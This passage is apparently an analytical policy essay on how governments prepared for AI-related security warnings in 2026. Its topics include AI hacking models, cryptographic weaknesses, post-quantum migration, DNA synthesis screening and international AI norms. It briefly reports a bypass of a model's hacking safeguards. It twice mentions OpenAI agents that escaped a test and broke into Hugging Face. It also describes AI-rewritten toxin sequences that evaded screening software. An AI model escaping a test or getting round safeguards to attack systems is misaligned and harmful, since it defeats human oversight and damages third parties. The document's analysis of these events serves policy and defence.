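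Anthropic itself released two stronger models on 9 June. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking, but only Glasswing partners received Mythos 5. On 1 September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

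The adaptation buffer is the period before a capability becomes widely available. Similar test scores did not end it, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can still block requests and watch for misuse. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without such safeguards, which would end the buffer between December 2026 and June 2027. Mozilla needed only weeks, but the open-source maintainers' four-year backlog would last far beyond June 2027.

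In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance of English-speaking countries wrote that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies signed a similar letter, reported in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In one of the best documented AI break-ins of the period, OpenAI's models accidentally attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

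It is hard to tell whether AI has increased the number of attacks. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in December that there had been more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. Burnham has also said that AI enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. LBC does not report what he counted as an attack or how many of November's attacks involved AI. In the same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still forecasting AI-powered ransomware, which it considered "highly likely" before 2028, according to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*.

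Even a reliable count of attacks would not settle whether Glasswing worked. Attacks could rise because more people have capable models, even if the early repairs prevented some.

### Washington from April to June

The US government was already discussing AI and cyberattacks when Anthropic announced the model. About a week earlier, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about how their models might help attackers, according to a CNBC report summarised in Awesome Capital's *Axios* (2026). On 7 April, the same day as the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of major banks to an urgent meeting to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s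 New AI* (2026).

Deciding on a policy took longer. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order that would require developers to prove new models safe before release, as drug companies must do with new drugs. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent, meanwhile, was privately complaining about slow progress and that officials were competing for control of the issue. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Why Trump Killed the AI Executive Order* reports that President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on 21 May, after invitations had gone out, citing competition with China.

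On 2 June Trump signed a softer, voluntary order, Executive Order 14409. PPC Land points out that its structure closely resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The government had therefore deliberately given up part of its preparation, and a lack of warning does not explain that decision.

Ten days later officials took a much harder line. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the administration also stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public.

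In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter had given no details. It understood that somebody had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its account is accurate, officials suspended everyone's access to the models without first checking whether the bypass gave attackers anything new.

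The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. During the restrictions, Glasswing partners lost access to the newer of the two models they were using for defence.

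### Preparation or improvisation

The warning led to preparation when the people who received it controlled what needed fixing. Banks could review their defences and Mozilla could repair its browser without waiting for Congress. An executive order also followed eight weeks after the announcement, which is quick for a government.

The government's handling of the models themselves looks much more like improvisation. Officials had 66 days between the April announcement and the June directive. They spent some of that time arguing over which agency should lead, and finished with an order that gave them no power to stop a release. When they decided they needed to stop one, they used an export law, which was poorly suited to the problem because an American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign one.

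This part of the case supports the political explanation better than the claim about unpreparedness. The officials had a specific warning and understood it well enough to brief the banks. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the delay and the order's milder wording largely to the influence of technology executives, and expects rivalry between agencies to hamper implementation. A defender of the strong claim could plausibly reply that a government with a tested procedure would have had less to argue about in May, but this government had inherited the beginnings of such a procedure and abolished it.

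Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that the hasty response could also discourage future warnings. A developer that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model may hesitate to tell officials after seeing what happened to Anthropic. They consider Mythos a fairly easy case because defenders may have needed only a few weeks to patch their software, while stockpiles and vaccines take far longer to prepare. The patching figures suggest that even this case was easy only for well-funded software makers.

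### Weaknesses in cryptography

The December warning was about the mathematics that software uses to keep information secret. Much of it depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but would need an impractical amount of time to recover them from the product. RSA, a widely used method of encryption, relies on that difference, and elliptic curve cryptography relies on a similar one.

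On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography now in use. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government, which helped decide what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out how long after the first discovery the public was warned.

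Three days earlier, three federal bodies, including the NSA, had issued their own warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and "valid".

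Nobody has said publicly how serious the weaknesses are. According to Gongora's *Digital security*, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. This may have been a precaution, since a weakness can reduce the work an attack requires and still leave the attack impractical. Experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

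### A replacement prepared for another threat

Defenders already had alternative cryptographic methods to move to. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and similar methods. No such computer exists yet, but his warning identified which methods it would break. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and completed the first three "post-quantum" standards in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the new weaknesses do not affect these standards, which rely on different mathematics.

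If NIST had started only when the AI companies reported their discoveries and had taken just as long, it would have finished in about 2034. The earlier warning therefore saved defenders about eight years on this step.

Installing the replacements takes years more. In June 2026 the White House gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for important systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. Britain's targets are 2031 for the highest priorities and 2035 for the rest. These dates are in line with experience, since NIST found that an earlier and smaller change, from one standard cipher to its successor, took 23 years (reported in Qryptonic, 2025).

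Web traffic is well ahead of these deadlines. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* quotes Whitehouse as saying that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Cloudflare puts the share at 73% for human traffic reaching its network. A few companies can convert a large share of web traffic by updating browsers and servers, but a hospital or railway may have old internal networks that nobody has fully mapped. Some devices have built-in cryptography that checks whether a software update is genuine. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that this cryptography can be impossible to change after purchase, so owners may have to replace the equipment.

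Organisations have left much of the work unfinished despite being warned. Gongora describes organisations that accept the threat and know they must act, but ask whether they can wait a few more years. They would pay for new equipment now to prevent a loss that may come in the 2030s, possibly under different managers. Similar incentives delayed action on asbestos, though these organisations would bear more of the eventual damage themselves.

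Organizations can convert their systems faster when they treat the work as urgent. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their own conversions from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both are young companies with plenty of money and the best AI tools, so their timetable is a poor guide to how quickly a railway could convert. But it suggests that some of the time originally planned for the response wasn't needed.

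### Secrets already stolen

For some information even a quick conversion would come too late. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data so that they can read it when a method becomes available, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. Suppose that information must stay secret for *x* years, that an organisation needs *y* years to convert its systems, and that attackers will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years. Everything the organisation sends before it converts stays secret for long enough only if

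*z* ≥ *x* + *y*.

If a hospital needs 4 years to convert to new encryption and its records must stay private for 20, the old encryption has to last another 24 years. The hospital may therefore run out of time to convert long before anyone can break the old encryption. Converting in 1 year would reduce the requirement only to 21 years. For payment instructions, which may need to stay secret for only a few days, the same speedup would cut the requirement from about 4 years to about 1.

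### Acting on a secret warning

There was good reason to tell governments first, because details of a weakness could help attackers long before most organisations finished converting. But the organisations that have to convert know very little. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security specialist Christopher Soghoian complains that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had published one brief statement without technical details, while the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet. The most useful technical information had come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

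Some of the resulting confusion was avoidable. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the three new standards. One paper described a quantum method that would be faster in theory, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said this had no practical effect on today's systems, though it lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice those standards use, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Two days later the government told everyone to move quickly to the same standards. Readers could easily have connected the two announcements and concluded that the new standards were the problem. The companies first said publicly that the findings were unrelated on 5 December.

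An organisation that has already planned its conversion can follow the advice without knowing which old algorithm is weak, because the steps are the same in every case. Secrecy is more of a problem for an organisation that can convert only a few systems this year and does not know which are most exposed.

Officials may also want fewer discoveries. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. A pause would leave fewer dangerous secrets for somebody to steal from the companies. The companies answer that it would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, and that early discovery gives defenders time. The second argument holds only if defenders use that time, which is a reason to measure conversion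 as closely as new attacks.

### When one preparation serves against two threats

Whitehouse said the discovery was broadly within the scenarios the NCSC had considered, "even if this was unexpected". The forecast had identified the right target but expected the danger to come from quantum computers, not AI mathematicians. Although these threats are very different, both may solve the same few mathematical problems that existing cryptography relies on, so one set of replacements can help against both.

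This complicates the choice between tailored plans and general capacity. In the earlier example, implementation took 4 months with a plan tailored to the right threat, 12 with one tailored to the wrong threat, and 6 with general capacity. Now suppose that the tailored plan also works against a share *q* of the other threats, because they attack the same weak point. If the forecast is right with probability *p*, the plan takes on average

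12 − 8(*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)) months.

With *p* at 50% and *q* at zero, the average is 8 months, and general capacity is better. If *q* rises to 60%, the average falls to 5.6 months, and the tailored plan is slightly better. A planner should therefore ask both how likely the forecast is to come true and what else would attack the same weak point. Britain's influenza plan did badly on this test because it left out measures that would have helped against a coronavirus.

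Cryptographers were also somewhat lucky, because AI might have found a serious weakness in the new mathematics before the old. It has come closer to doing so than one might expect from the term "post-quantum standard". In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack affected no production systems. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for such a discovery, since standards bodies were still choosing among candidates and could easily drop a weak one.

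The same discovery would be far more expensive after a worldwide conversion. The NSA therefore wants new equipment to have enough spare memory and processing power to accept another set of algorithms later. The spare capacity would be useful whichever algorithm is broken next, but buyers have to pay for it before they know whether they will need it.

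## When technologies combine or norms are weak

The software and cryptography warnings of 2026 each concerned a single technology, and nobody doubted that breaking into a bank or a hospital was wrong. Warning is less useful when a danger arises only when two technologies are combined, because the experts on each may see nothing alarming. It is also less useful when people have not agreed what counts as misuse or who must respond to it.

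### Forty-five pairs

Governments usually organise monitoring by technology, so that one office follows AI and another follows biotechnology. The trouble is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of technologies. Each of *n* technologies can combine with *n* − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

Ten technologies form 45 possible pairs, and 20 form 190. If a team needed a month to study each technology or pair, it would finish ten technologies in ten months but need almost four more years for the pairs, by which time its first findings would be badly out of date.

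Officials can safely ignore most pairs of technologies. Crewless ships and embryo editing, for example, have little to do with each other. AI is in only 9 of the 45 pairs, but those 9 probably include many of the important ones because AI is useful in almost every field. An AI office could cover them fairly cheaply by placing one person in each of the nine other offices.

The Chinese scholar Qi Haotian, in a reply published in Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, argues that the most serious risks arise when AI is combined with other technologies and with weak institutions. AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is poor and materials cross borders easily. A deepfake does limited harm alone but can do much more as part of a coordinated campaign in a fragile country. If Qi is right, a government has to monitor its own weaknesses as well as new technologies,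 and no technology office is likely to see that as its job.

### Who watches AI and biology

AI and biology make a good test case because several American agencies already watch parts of the problem.

| What happens | Who is watching |
|---|---|
| An AI model gets better at biological work | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, if the developer agrees to a test |
| A laboratory plans risky research | National Institutes of Health and other funders |
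| A customer orders synthetic DNA | The supplier, with the FBI receiving reports of suspicious orders |
| A laboratory keeps a dangerous pathogen | Health and agriculture departments |
| Biological material crosses the border | Customs and Border Protection, with the Commerce Department controlling exports |

A warning can easily reach one of these bodies when only another can use it. Suppose the Center finds that a model is unusually good at redesigning proteins. The companies that check DNA orders would most need to know, since their software may no longer recognise what customers are buying, but they would not learn this from the Center's testing alone. Border officers have a more basic problem. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that they can seize suspect material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

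Governments have begun to deal with the division of labour. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health as saying that all of biomedical research must assess and monitor risks. A duty shared that widely may leave no one in charge. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a more specific proposal, S. 3741, which would require a review of all federal biosecurity powers and a plan to close the gaps between them.

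Britain has instead created a body for this pair of technologies. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that the laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This should bring the right experts together in one building, but a government could not afford to do the same for many of the other 44 pairs.

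### What DNA suppliers check

Biologists rarely need to extract a gene from an organism, because they can order the DNA from a company that makes it from the sequence. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how companies screen these orders. They compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and they check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. Software does the comparison well for familiar hazards. In a blind test by NIST, described in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern.

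Screening of DNA orders grew through "a progression of reactive steps" (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2002 researchers made poliovirus from chemicals. In 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not checked the buyer adequately (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Leading companies agreed a common procedure, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, still calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer.

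On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy, fifteen months after its own deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. NIST will test the screening software. Benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

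The policy's main gap is the private market. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the federal government funds about 75% of American life sciences research, so the policy should reach most researchers. But a privately funded company can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about customers splitting an order among suppliers so that none sees all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part.

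Rules elsewhere are mostly weaker. The European Commission has proposed compulsory screening with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins do not expect it to become law before 2027. British guidance is voluntary, though The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers are considering legislation. China and India have no national policy, although large Chinese suppliers have joined the industry's voluntary scheme.

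### Sequences that AI has rewritten

Screening software recognises hazards by their resemblance to known ones. AI protein-design programs can reduce that resemblance by changing a protein's sequence while preserving its shape, and possibly its function. An AI evaluator or a DNA supplier working alone might not have noticed this problem.

Two Microsoft researchers, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, described a weakness in DNA screening software in a technical report in October 2023. They and several colleagues then worked with four DNA companies to measure it, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that they used AI to rewrite the sequences of toxic proteins into more than 75,000 variants, which the screening software did not catch consistently. The researchers worked entirely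 on computers, so they did not show that any of the variants would be dangerous.

The software's makers wrote and distributed patches before the study appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2025. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The companies had nearly two years between the first report and publication, which was enough because only a few organisations had to change their software and all of them had paid staff. Mozilla had similar advantages when it patched Firefox.

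In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the repaired tools could still recognise rewritten sequences cut into short pieces. Two of the four tools did this well without further changes, even for the shortest pieces that the new American policy covers. Of the others, one missed too many hazards and one flagged too many harmless sequences, but newer versions of both improved. The test was somewhat easy because it used designs that at least three of the four tools had already detected when whole, so it provides little evidence about the designs that the repaired tools missed. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software.

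The remaining danger is a protein that works but looks almost nothing like a natural one. Wittmann and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with harmless proteins, which suggest that current design programs rarely produce such a protein. They expect the programs to improve and want new screening methods that predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* makes the same case. These methods are not ready for use, and a very short piece of DNA may not contain enough information for them.

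AI is getting better at biological design. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from August 2026 in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. The article sensibly concludes that screening software needs a permanent maintenance budget, since a tool that passes a test today may fail one next year.

### One check for many combinations

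The best reply to concerns about the number of possible pairs is that governments do not have to foresee every combination if many of them need the same supplies. Suppose that somebody could combine any of 8 kinds of AI tool with any of 5 kinds of laboratory service, making 40 combinations. If all of them need made-to-order DNA, one check on DNA orders guards against all 40, and nobody has to predict which tool will become dangerous first. The new cryptographic standards similarly protect against both quantum computers and AI mathematicians.

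Compulsory screening of DNA orders has unusually wide support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, signed an open letter asking for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) sets out a strategy for the whole field. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, summarise its goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Honest customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily, and criminals should not be able to tell which suppliers are lax.

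The last of these goals matters more than it may seem. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those do it well, a supplier chosen at random would catch a dangerous order 72% of the time. Someone who did not know which suppliers were lax would therefore run a high risk of being reported on the first attempt, but anyone with that knowledge could avoid the check by ordering from one of them.

Lax suppliers in other countries also weaken the check. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are Chinese. Mehta and Hopkins are more optimistic about what the United States can do alone. American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers that want their business would have to screen orders, and Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could cover roughly half of global orders.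 That would be a large improvement, but the suppliers that fill the other half may have no such incentive to screen.

Some dangerous work also avoids the check. Gronvall points out that biologists can modify existing organisms without ordering a new genome, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. The research organisation RAND likewise warns that no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Many combinations, such as deepfakes with a social media campaign, don't require anyone to order physical supplies.

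Monitoring is much easier where a shared supply point exists. In the example, a government would have to watch closely how AI affects the screening software, which is one pair of technologies instead of 40.

### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He Jiankui had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a reliable way to prevent infection in such cases. The girls therefore stood to gain little, and the editing might have damaged other parts of their DNA.

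Scientists had anticipated this for years. The editing method, CRISPR, dates from 2012. In April 2015 another Chinese team reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, scientists at an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. The Chinese Academy of Sciences helped organise the summit.

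Some colleagues knew of He Jiankui's plan. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford researcher, later said he had told him that it was reckless. The Associated Press reported in 2019 that Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, had learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected by email and asked not to hear any more about it. Neither Porteus nor Mello made his concerns public.

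The summit's statement did not say who would decide whether society agreed, or what a scientist should do on hearing that somebody was going ahead. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies made the position less clear by concluding that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions. He Jiankui's foreign colleagues could reasonably have wondered whether his project was forbidden or merely unwise, and whether a Chinese hospital had approved it. Investigators later found that he had forged the ethical approval.

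China's health ministry had barred fertility clinics since 2003 from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but breaking the rule was not a crime. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Prosecutors had to use a law written for a different purpose, much as American officials used an export law against Claude Fable 5.

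### What China changed afterwards

China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and respect ethical principles. An amendment to the criminal law that took effect two months later made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. In 2023 the government extended its rules on ethical review to universities and research institutes as well as hospitals. The sociologist Joy Zhang objected that these rules still did too little about private companies.

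Unlike the 2015 statement, the criminal law names a particular act and makes the police and courts responsible for responding. An American scientist who heard of a similar plan today would know that it was illegal in China, though calling the Chinese police might still seem drastic. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended setting up a way to report suspected cases.

Judging by the dates, legislators could have prepared earlier. The amendment took effect about 27 months after the scandal. If they had started when the first embryo study appeared in April 2015 and worked at the same speed, the law would have been in force by July 2017, well before the pregnancy. No powerful industry stood to lose from the law. The case therefore fits the claim about unpreparedness better than asbestos does, because the government was willing to act but failed to plan. However, legislators might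 have worked more slowly without a scandal, and a man who forged documents might have ignored the law anyway.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Existing norms on AI are much like the 2015 statement on embryos. Chesterman notes that most international commitments on AI are not binding. The United Nations found in 2024 that only seven countries, all wealthy, had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

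The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have recently started to talk about it. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

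The channel is the most practical of these steps because it gives officials somebody to call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes a crisis in which a criminal group attacks one country and makes the attack seem to come from the other. Officials could then use the channel to find out the truth before either government retaliates. But the channel only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined to take a call.

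The two governments also need to agree on what to report, and "human control" is too vague to settle this. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, people had started the test and could stop it, but nobody had intended the attack. One government might call that a loss of control and the other an ordinary security failure. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden made a clearer commitment, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which at least identifies one decision a machine must not make.

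ChinaTalk suggests adding DNA screening to the talks. Screening would make a much better norm than human control because a violation is easy to define as a company making DNA without checking the order. Each government could also punish the companies on its own territory. The American position would be stronger if Congress first extended screening to private customers, since Washington can hardly ask Beijing for a rule it does not apply at home.

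### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

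The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact could cover the countries that matter most. The group normally works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, which makes them easier to agree on but harder to enforce. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Britain will therefore be asking other countries to accept principles that are not yet in its own law.

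The disclosure section could be the most valuable. If governments agreed on a definition of an AI incident and a deadline for reporting one, officials in any member country would know when a developer had broken the rule. A general promise of human oversight would add little to what Trump and Xi have already said.

### Whether norms can come before a crisis

Chesterman's view that major change requires a crisis suggests that the compact will achieve little for now. The record on autonomous weapons supports this. Governments have discussed them under a United Nations weapons convention since 2014 but have repeatedly failed to agree on a definition. Chesterman observes that countries better able to use such weapons have tended to be less willing to accept limits on them. Many governments have also quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathise with its cause.

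As a counterexample, governments used the same convention in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Those weapons had limited military value, so armies gave up little. Advanced AI is worth far more to the countries that have it, so a ban on developing it would be harder to agree on. A duty to report AI incidents would be closer to the laser ban, because those countries would give up much less.

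Weak norms may also grow stronger. Chesterman points out that many countries accepted the first commitments in human rights law because these demanded little, and that the law became more demanding later. Qi recommends a similar approach to AI, in which the United States and China start with small technical exchanges and build trust through practice. Human rights law took decades to strengthen, which may be too long for AI if it is advancing as fast as its developers say.

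A harmless demonstration of a risk can sometimes lead to safeguards without a crisis. Biologists restrained their own work on recombinant DNA before anyone was hurt, and DNA companies began screening after the poliovirus and smallpox episodes, not after an attack. The break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, could have a similar effect on rules for AI. But enforcement can be slow to follow. In the United States, sixteen years passed between the first voluntary guidance on DNA screening and a policy with serious penalties.
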